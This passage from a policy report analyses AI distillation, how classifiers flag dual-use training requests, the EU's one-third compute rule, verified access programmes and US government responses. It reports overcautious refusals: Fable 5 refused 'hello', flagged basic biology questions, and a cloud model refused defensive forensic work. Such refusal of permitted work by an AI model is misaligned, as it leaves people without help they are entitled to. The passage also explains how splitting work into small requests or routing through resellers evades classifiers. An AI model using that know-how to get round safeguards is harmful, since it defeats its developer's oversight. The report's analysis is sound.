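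The formula is not specific to insurance. If x were a program with a flaw, y⁺ a working exploit and y⁻ one that crashed, the same code would train a model to attack software. The code loads the pairs from a file, and the frontier model that writes the code may never read that file.

Other requests have the same problem:

| Request | Ordinary use | Capability building | What the request often leaves out |
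|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a support bot | 3,000 of the insurer's own replies | 100,000 reasoning traces from a frontier model | Where the examples came from |
| Write a preference-training loop | Polite replies preferred to curt ones | Working exploits preferred to failed ones | What the pairs contain |
| Build coding tasks for reinforcement learning | 50 tasks in the insurer's claims software | 50,000 tasks in many languages | How many tasks there are |
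| Grade a student model's answers | Checking a bot before launch | Rewards for a large training run | What happens to the scores |
| Speed up a GPU kernel | Running a finished model more cheaply | Pretraining on 10,000 chips | The size and kind of job |
| Train a defensive security model | Finding flaws in the company's own code | Finding flaws in other people's code | Who will hold the finished model |

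The grading request may look harmless even to a careful reader, because a teacher could write a nearly identical request about homework. A GPU kernel does the same calculation whether a company is training a model or running a finished one.

The defensive security model is the hardest case because the code, the data and even the finished model can be identical whether the owner uses it for good or harm. Anthropic similarly holds that whether high-risk security work, such as writing exploits, is legitimate depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. It classes fixing known flaws as benign, so its cyber classifiers should allow the kind of defensive work that OpenAI thinks can pass on hacking skill.

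A frontier model has access to more evidence when it works as an agent inside a company's files. A configuration file might list 10,000 chips, or a folder might hold another model's reasoning traces. But someone who wants to hide that evidence can give the agent a small copy of the project, have it fix the code there, and then run the fixed code on the real machines.

### Where to draw the line

A developer or government could sort these requests by topic, computing power, volume, the customer's identity, their stated purpose, or how much the student model improves.

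| Dividing line | What it catches | What it misses | Effect of splitting the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Open requests about pretraining or exploits | General-purpose code and harmless-looking training data | One function on its own looks like ordinary programming |
| Compute | Very large training runs | Small datasets with large effects | Several companies can each stay under the limit |
| Volume | Bulk collection of answers | Small, well-chosen datasets and most engineering help | Many accounts can each stay under the limit, unless the developer links them |
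| Identity | Known or banned developers | False names, and trusted customers who publish a risky model | A contractor can send part of the work |
| Stated purpose | Careless or candid customers | Anyone who lies or later changes their mind | Each part can have a true and harmless description |
| Measured gain | Dangerous models, however their owners made them | Owners who don't test or don't report | Several small gains can add up unnoticed |

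The volume of data alone is a poor guide to whether a job is ordinary post-training or capability building. The insurer's job involves summarising 50,000 letters, about a hundred times the 486 sessions that made CTF-Dojo's student model better at hacking exercises. A limit low enough to block those 486 sessions would also block many ordinary office tasks.

A customer's identity and stated purpose are more useful for holding the customer responsible afterwards than for judging a request. A security firm might give its real name and truthfully say that it is training a model to protect its clients, then publish the model's parameters a year later to attract engineers.

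The measured gain in a model's hacking ability is the criterion that comes closest to the risk at issue. A tester would give the model the same hacking tests before and after training and compare the scores. A customer support bot would show little or no gain, while a student model that had learned to write exploits would show a large one, whatever its owner had said the training was for. Comparing each new version with the original model, instead of the previous version, would also stop an owner from hiding a large gain in several small steps.

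This test can mislead if the original model is prompted badly. In PostTrainBench, a better prompt alone raised the untrained models' scores, so a tester could credit training with a gain that needed only a better prompt. The tester also has to compare the gain with what attackers can already get. Anthropic makes this comparison in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Its hypothetical example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but rates zero today because every scanner finds it. By the same logic, a student model that gains 20 points but remains worse than a free open-weight model adds little danger.

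Nobody can measure a student model's capability gain until the model has been trained, and the teacher's developer normally never sees the student. Measured gain could work as a condition for publishing a model, but a classifier can't use it to decide whether to answer a request.

### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union has had to draw a line of this kind for its AI Act. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. It doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) gave its answer in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the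 risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in training. For many large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training, counting repeats. If a modifier trains the whole model, P is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

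C_mod / C_orig = D_mod / D_orig

To reach the threshold, the modifier therefore has to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the original model has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the modifier would reach the threshold at 6 trillion.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model is classed as having systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it isn't.

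The rule makes sense for its own purpose, which is to spare small companies a lot of paperwork. The European Commission chose a relative limit so that those who modify small models and large ones face roughly the same test. It accepted that few modifications would meet the test in 2025 and expected the number to grow. The Commission confirms in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning falls outside the rule. A modifier that exceeds the limit usually has to document only its own changes, but it takes on the full duties for systemic risk if the original model was already subject to them.

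The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, they require a case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption of significant change above one third. A small modification with a large effect could in principle meet the underlying test, although the FAQ describes the one-third rule as if it were the whole test.

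### Why small datasets pass under it

The one-third rule is a poor test of whether distillation builds capability. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes S1.1, a dataset of 1,000 mathematics and science questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The examples average 10,038 tokens, so the dataset contains about 10 million tokens. Training the 1.54-billion-parameter model on it five times would use about 50 million tokens, or one 120,000th of the amount needed to exceed the rule's threshold.

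The fixed limits don't help much in telling ordinary post-training from capability building. Five passes over S1.1 with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 10^19 operations, more than 3,000 times below the lower of the two limits.

Fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to improve a model's reasoning, and in extreme settings ten have worked, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). More data can make the result worse. The choice of examples may matter less when the teacher is strong. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a student trained on 1,000 traces picked at random from a larger collection did better than one trained on LIMO, a carefully selected set of 817 examples, and about as well as one trained on S1K, another carefully selected set. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that training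 only a small add-on to the model was also effective.

Most of this research is about mathematics and programming exercises, so it doesn't show that 1,000 examples can teach a model to break into a company's network. The survey also describes small datasets that "improve or elicit" reasoning. A pretrained model may already know most of the mathematics, and the examples may mainly teach it to work through a problem step by step. In that case, training has adapted an ability the model already had, even if its test score doubles. The boundary between adaptation and capability building is therefore uncertain in principle as well as hard to observe. The distinction hardly matters to someone defending a network, because the attacker has the new skill either way.

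Compute is a reasonable guide to what a model learns in pretraining, because the developer has to run the operations that produce that learning. With distillation, much of the value comes from a teacher model that somebody else trained, and the Commission explicitly leaves the teacher's training out of the student's compute total. The Commission does count the operations used to generate private training data towards the separate limit of 10^25 operations for systemic risk, including for examples the developer discards. But generating text takes far less compute than pretraining. A teacher with a trillion parameters would need roughly 2 × 10^19 operations to write 10 million tokens, about a 500,000th of that limit.

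*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier ability while staying under a training-compute limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model use more computation for each answer. Companies can also stay under the limit by splitting the work. If four companies in turn each add 30% of the original model's compute, they more than double the total, but none crosses the one-third threshold alone. Regulators would also struggle to notice this because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, they depend on figures that the companies report themselves.

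Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. To catch five passes over S1.1, the Commission would have to set the limit at about 1/360,000 of the original compute. The insurer would reach that same limit with five passes over 10,000 letters and replies of about 1,000 tokens each.

A rule could instead sort modifications by kind. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and larger fine-tuning as substantial. The proposal avoids the problem with compute but gets some easy cases wrong. An insurer that used human feedback to make its bot more polite would have made a substantial modification, while a developer that trained on 1,000 frontier reasoning traces could argue that its fine-tuning was minor.

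### How many flags are right

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because very few requests belong in the restricted category. As an illustration, suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are restricted, and its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.02% of the rest. It correctly flags 90 requests and wrongly flags about 200, so only about 31% of its flags are right.

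In general, if π is the share of requests that are restricted, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Moving the classifier's threshold changes both rates:

| Threshold (illustrative) | Restricted requests caught | Restricted requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
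|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: r = 70%, f = 0.005% | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58% |
| Middle: r = 90%, f = 0.02% | 90 | 10 | 200 | 31% |
| Wide: r = 98%, f = 0.1% | 98 | 2 | 1,000 | 9% |

Moving from the middle setting to the wide one catches eight more restricted requests and flags 800 more harmless ones. That could be acceptable if a slightly weaker model answers the flagged requests, but not if the users lose their accounts.

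The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common restricted requests are, which the developer may not know. If there were 1,000 of them instead of 100, 82% of the middle setting's flags would be correct. If there were ten, 4% would be. The total number of flags is weak evidence of how many are correct. The middle setting flags 0.029% of all requests, very close to the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic first expected its limit on Fable 5 to affect. That estimate alone would be consistent with a classifier whose flags were nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

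The overall false-alarm rate also understates the rate for people doing machine learning, because a classifier for model development will hardly ever flag a request for a recipe or a holiday plan. If all 200 wrong flags fall on 10,000 requests from people doing machine learning, their false-alarm rate is 2%, a hundred times the overall rate. A researcher who sends 50 such requests in a day then has about a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag, assuming each request has the same chance of being wrongly flagged.

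Splitting a restricted project into small requests helps a customer evade the classifier. If the project is split into 30 ordinary-looking requests and the classifier has a 10% chance of flagging each one, it will flag three on average. If the only consequence is that those three go to another model, the frontier model still handles the other 27. The flags are more useful if the developer reviews them together, since three in one project are more suspicious than one in a researcher's week. But an honest university group that trains models every day will also accumulate flags, so the developer still needs to know something about the customer.

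### What researchers ran into

In June 2026, according to Futurism, the AI chip research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5's filters were interfering with its programming and its research on GPU inference, which means running finished models efficiently. This is a real example of the GPU-kernel case from the table. SemiAnalysis had a plausible ordinary purpose, but much of the code it needs would also help someone train a frontier model.

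Will Brown, who leads research at the AI start-up Prime Intellect, told Wired that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public that it didn't trust anybody else to do AI research. Prime Intellect builds models too, so it had a commercial reason to object. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that other critics feared the limit, which was hidden at first, would hinder AI research in the public interest. According to Mint, some users found that the model would not analyse information Anthropic had published about it.

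Fable 5's biology safeguards made plainer mistakes. They flagged one user's request, "Tell me about mitochondria", and moved a journalist at Understanding AI to a weaker model for asking what protein is. The protein question worked normally a day later. Derya Unutmaz, a cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 refused everything he typed, even "hello". He suspected that his earlier conversations about biology were the cause. These errors show that a developer may launch a filter that stops obviously harmless questions, but they don't show how accurate the separate filter for model development was.

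Anthropic deliberately accepted that its safeguards would affect some legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a product manager there, told Axios that some legitimate security work might go to a weaker model at launch (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Anthropic's safety margin also covers a large fraction of low-risk security requests, such as scanning public systems.

For a security team, the delay caused by a refusal can matter more than a weaker answer. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives an example from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the cloud model it normally used refused to help with the forensic work. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. The agents faced no such refusals because OpenAI had removed their model's safeguards for a test.

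Bianco works for the security company Cisco and doesn't say how long the delay was. His example is still useful because the refused request was plainly defensive and Hugging Face was an unusually capable customer. A hospital in the same position might have no open-weight model ready and nobody who could set one up. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep another model available.

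Nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal. People post screenshots of absurd refusals, while customers who get a good answer have no reason to mention it. A restricted developer that gets caught is also unlikely to complain in public. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by having outsiders check a random sample of flagged requests and publishing the share that were correctly flagged.

### Verified access

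If a request doesn't show who is asking and why, a developer can check the customer in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do for security work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started with automated identity checks in February, then added further tiers for people willing to prove that they defend computer systems. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic divided its equivalent, the *Cyber Verification Program*, into three tiers in October 2026.

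| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: identity, a paid plan and a physical security key | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing |
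| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis and sorting reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Professional record, background checks and company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorisation to test critical systems, and a review with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids |

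Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though it says Red Team decisions currently take longer. A company that applies after a break-in will therefore probably get its answer too late. Anthropic warns that even after approval, its classifiers may block permitted work, and by default it requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. OpenAI reduces refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra only for Daybreak Red members. Independent researchers can apply only for Daybreak Blue, so approval doesn't change the safeguards they face in OpenAI's best model.

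Neither company lists model training among the work its programme covers. Anthropic says its programme changes only the cyber safeguards. Suppose a security firm with Red Team Access wants to train a defensive model across many chips. Claude may help the firm write exploits for an authorised test, but a request for help with distributed training could still fall back to a weaker model. Membership also doesn't permit the firm to train a competing model on Claude's outputs.

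Verifying people who use a frontier model to train other models would be harder than verifying security testers. When a tester breaks into a bank's network, the bank can confirm that it gave permission, and Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Nobody has comparable authority over a model that doesn't exist yet. The frontier developer would have to ask where the training data came from, how much compute the project will use, how well the finished model can hack, and who will be able to download it. It would also have to check again after training, because the model's hacking ability matters most and can't be measured before then.

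Answering those questions might be worthwhile for a university laboratory or a careful start-up if it led to fewer wrong flags. But the applicant would be describing its unreleased model to a company that may sell a competing one and would decide whether to help. An independent body could check the applicant instead and tell the developer only whether it had passed.

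## What governments have done

During 2026, American developers asked their government for help against distillation. By early December, the government had accused Chinese companies by name, advised developers on how to respond and threatened sanctions, but its new binding rules dealt with chips.

### From a company's complaint to a White House memo

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which can investigate and make recommendations but can't pass bills. Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek's employees reach its models through outside services that hid the source of the requests, and said that employees had also written code to collect answers automatically.

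The complaint about free-riding mainly concerns business and the US lead in AI, although Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* notes that OpenAI also raised national security risks. By November, OpenAI was mainly warning that a copied model would help with attacks the original would refuse to assist. This change of emphasis was not necessarily opportunistic, because OpenAI's models had become much better at hacking in the meantime.

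The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 22 April. The bill's sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, argued that the copying of AI models is theft of American intellectual property and that China must not get the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

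The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). The memorandum states that foreign entities, mostly in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models.

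In NSTM-4, the government promises to tell developers about the tactics and people involved, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign companies accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. None of this requires developers to do anything, and the government could explore measures without imposing any penalty. Within a day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing.

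The memo gives both commercial and security reasons. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios's objection to foreigners "exploiting American expertise and innovation". Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his warning that distillation also lets them strip out security protocols. But he accepts that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities and says that companies sell them for less. A slightly worse model can still win customers on price, but the danger it poses depends on whether it keeps the original's hacking skill.

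### Threats and advice

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July prompted the first open threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the government could sanction foreign companies that steal from American ones (PetaPixel, *The US is Concerned Over ‘IP Theft’ by Chinese AI Labs*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 through an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. He didn't explain how the government knew (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

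Bessent then wrote in a post that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" (reproduced in Key4biz's *AI, il Tesoro Usa minaccia sanzioni contro Moonshot*). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Both officials called the offence theft.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, which recommends steps to developers but doesn't require them. It describes the harm as a threat to American "technological leadership", which comes close to stating outright the motive of protecting the national lead.

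The agencies also claim more than the White House had, calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development and saying that the Chinese government probably knows about it. They infer distillation's central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much the companies wanted the data, but even a large campaign can contribute only modestly to a finished model. Just Security, which favours sanctions, had conceded in the spring that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular company.

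In October, the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define distillation attacks with industry and to develop voluntary standards for preventing them. NIST would have to start within 180 days, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for finishing. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one sponsor stressed how expensive it is for American companies to stay ahead. Whitesides also gave a safety reason, saying that each month China is delayed is a month to build safeguards.

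| Measure (2026) | Who must act | Legal force | Main reason given | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, April | Federal agencies | Policy; no duties for companies | Theft, national lead, lost safeguards | Issued |
| H.R. 8283, April | Federal agencies | Would require assessments; blocking sanctions optional | Theft, national security, cyber risk | Approved in committee; not law |
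| Joint advisory, September | Developers | Recommendations | National lead | Published |
| AI Cyber Defense Act, October | NIST | Would require NIST to act; standards voluntary | Cost of staying ahead, time for safeguards | Referred to committee; not law |
| Commerce rule on overseas data centres, November | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Binding | Chinese access to restricted chips | In effect |
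| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Makers of chips and chip-making equipment | Would be binding | Chinese access to advanced chips | Cleared for the defence bill; not law |

The last row shows where Congress has been able to agree. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach other measures to it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the three chip bills on 3 December. Just Security had suggested in the spring that H.R. 8283 might also be attached to the defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283.

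Bills that aren't law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they will decide which ones return. The distillation bills have support from both parties, which improves their chances.

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of powerful models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would address a different problem, AI-driven AI development inside the frontier companies themselves, which neither H.R. 8283 nor a limit on customers can address.

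### The case that copying helps state hackers

CNAS made the fullest security case in its June report on adversarial distillation. It argues that Chinese models that match the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 will strengthen Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking groups that the United States links to the Chinese state. Volt Typhoon hid inside the networks of American critical infrastructure so it could act later, and Salt Typhoon broke into large American telephone companies. CNAS expects better models to make such intrusions faster, harder to detect and easier to repeat on a large scale.

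This is a forecast, and the report gives no case of either group using a distilled model. It does document that Chinese security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and others, and that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is evidence that capable Chinese models reach the state, although producing propaganda is very different from breaking into a telephone network.

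The forecast is still plausible. A state hacking group has staff, money and patience. It could run many intrusions at once if it had a model as capable as the ones AISI tested and no developer monitoring its use. It remains uncertain how much sooner distillation would give the group such a model.

On that point, CNAS relies partly on the volume of data. It cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that, even divided among three companies, this is orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

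The companies' shares were far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, so if those were of average length, it collected 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset. MiniMax, with nearly 80%, collected perhaps 18 to 49 times as much as R1 needed. An equal split would have given each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's dataset. The volumes are large enough to matter, but they are stronger evidence about MiniMax than about DeepSeek.

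CNAS's other evidence is indirect. It argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't spend so much on distillation if it didn't help them. It cites Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, who wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also points out that China has few companies selling expert-written training data and practice environments, so its developers may be getting such material from American models instead.

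CNAS acknowledges that nobody has measured how much distilled data improves Chinese models. A direct test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because their developers copied programming skill from American models or because they concentrated on programming, which customers pay for.

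CNAS concludes that policymakers can't wait for complete information. That seems right for measures with few downsides, such as letting developers compare warning signs. It is a weaker argument for cutting a large company off from the American financial system, which has serious downsides and would gain an unknown number of months.

The report's focus on foreign adversaries also shows in its definition, which counts distillation as adversarial only if it serves a foreign adversary or a company that adversary controls. If a Californian start-up used false accounts to copy GPT-6.2 Astra's coding skill and published the resulting model without safeguards, Volt Typhoon could download it as easily as a Chinese model, but CNAS's definition would not cover the start-up. H.R. 8283, which targets entities linked to "countries of concern", has the same gap.

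A practical reason for this is that the largest disclosed campaigns came from China, where American courts have little reach, whereas a Californian company can at least be sued. But a rule based only on cyber risk would depend on what the new model can do and who controls it, wherever its owner is based.

### Costs for Americans and China's reply

American developers have a commercial interest in these measures. The Straits Times describes their worry that cheap imitations could undercut them and take their customers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cited distillation in July when it argued for tighter export controls. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "ironic" that developers claim fair use when they train on public data and then restrict distillation. Microsoft sells other companies' models,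 so he has an interest as well.

Sanctions would also affect Americans who have never distilled anything. If the Treasury blocked Alibaba, an American insurer that had fine-tuned Qwen on its own letters might need a lawyer to determine whether it could keep using the model. Just Security supports the measures but expects hard questions of this kind, along with screening costs for cloud companies and disrupted payments and hosting contracts. Many people could be affected. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, citing Nikkei Asia, that every week since February, Chinese models have made up at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models.

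University researchers have reason to worry too, because many use open-weight Chinese models as teacher models or as the base for experiments. H.R. 8283 targets the companies that extract data, so it wouldn't directly forbid this research, but a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models would. PetaPixel, citing Axios, reports that the administration was considering such a ban in July.

Restrictions may also push Chinese companies to develop their own methods. CNAS presents distillation as one way these companies have responded to limits on chips, since it lets them use American computers for some of the work. If distillation became too expensive, they would have a strong reason to build the data industry that CNAS says they lack. That would probably slow them at first but leave them less dependent on American models later. The early delay might still help defenders, but restrictions are a poor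 way to secure a permanent lead.

China's commerce ministry responded to the July threats on 27 July. It called the American approach "AI hegemony" and a double standard, said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States seriously harmed China's interests. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

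The ministry's most specific argument is that Chinese models came out at around the same time as the leading American ones. This is weak evidence against distillation, because a company can spend a year pretraining its own model and still use an American model's answers in the last few weeks, or learn from the previous American generation throughout. But the timing does count against the idea that the Chinese companies merely copy.

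The ministry treats distillation as an ordinary technique and the accusations as a trade dispute. The European Union's one-third guideline applies whether or not the teacher model's developer gave permission.

### Why answers are harder to control than chips

American export controls work best on goods that have to be shipped. A chip has a maker, a buyer and a destination, so the Commerce Department can require a licence before it leaves the country. A model's parameters are a file, which is easier to smuggle but is still a distinct item that passes from one owner to another. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

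A developer can distill a model without importing chips or a copy of the model's weights. A developer in Shanghai can query an American model through a reseller in Singapore, and only ordinary-looking text crosses the border. As of June, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department didn't count cloud computing or answers from an API as items under its export rules. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make American companies more careful about dealing with it, but might therefore not forbid them to answer its requests.

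The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, is meant to close this gap. CNAS reads it as giving the Commerce Department power over both cloud services and APIs. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a power to license remote access to covered equipment. Renting a chip in a data centre plainly fits that description. Asking Claude a question is less clear, because it uses the same kind of chip but the customer controls only the prompt. If the bill becomes law, courts could have to decide whether it covers such use.

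The Commerce Department's November rule covers chips that overseas data centres use to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It could make large pretraining or reinforcement learning runs harder for those companies, and so limit what they can do with distilled data. It won't stop anyone from collecting the data or fine-tuning on a small set of it. On 23 November the department also added seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer accused of helping China get restricted chips.

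### Proposed legal tools

CNAS wants a government centre within NIST to write guidance on checking business customers' identities, mainly for smaller developers without their own investigators. CNAS also wants the United States to put foreign resellers on the Entity List if they route distillation traffic or don't check their customers properly. Resellers have already adapted to losing accounts, and one, CloseAI, includes the cost of bans in its ordinary operating expenses. A listed reseller can also reopen under another name, so CNAS wants developers to look for shared staff, payment channels and equipment.

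H.R. 8283 would require the government to examine how distillation attacks work and what damage they do. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply them with false accounts. It would have to report to Congress 30 days later and update the report annually for three years. Developers could share information with the government in confidence, but wouldn't have to. The reports might be more valuable than the penalties if the government published good evidence on how much distillation contributes to particular models.

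The bill would also create a public list of the companies it calls attackers. A committee of federal agencies would have to vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List. The president could separately freeze the companies' property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign threats. Just Security defends leaving this optional because the president could then offer to withhold the sanction if a company stops.

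CNAS thinks the president can act without waiting for Congress, by issuing an emergency order under the 1977 law. The order would first forbid American companies to sell AI services to named Chinese developers and freeze the resellers' property. If the distillation continued, the government would freeze the developers' property too. The first step fits the offence better because it withdraws the service that the developers misused. Neither step can stop a Chinese company from distilling another Chinese company's published model.

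Sharing information between developers raises two legal problems. The first is that developers are unsure whether antitrust law allows it. American regulators addressed a similar worry in 2014 by stating that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats shouldn't break antitrust law, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. Both Just Security and CNAS have called for equivalent guidance on distillation. The second problem is the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what service providers can disclose about customers' messages and records. The act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights and property, but it is unsettled how far that exception covers sharing across an industry.

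CNAS suggests that developers share hashes instead of messages. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and the same text always gives the same code. If OpenAI and Anthropic both recorded the same code for an unusual prompt, they would know they had both received it without showing each other what any customer wrote. But changing a single word changes an ordinary hash completely, so developers would have to hash something a collector can't vary as easily, such as the fixed part of a template or a payment detail, or use a hash that tolerates small changes.

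This protection would have few drawbacks and would be useful even if distillation saves Chinese companies only a few weeks. CNAS would limit it to technical signals and exclude personal information about legitimate users. This limit would reduce the risk to customers' privacy, but it wouldn't protect a start-up that one developer wrongly flagged.
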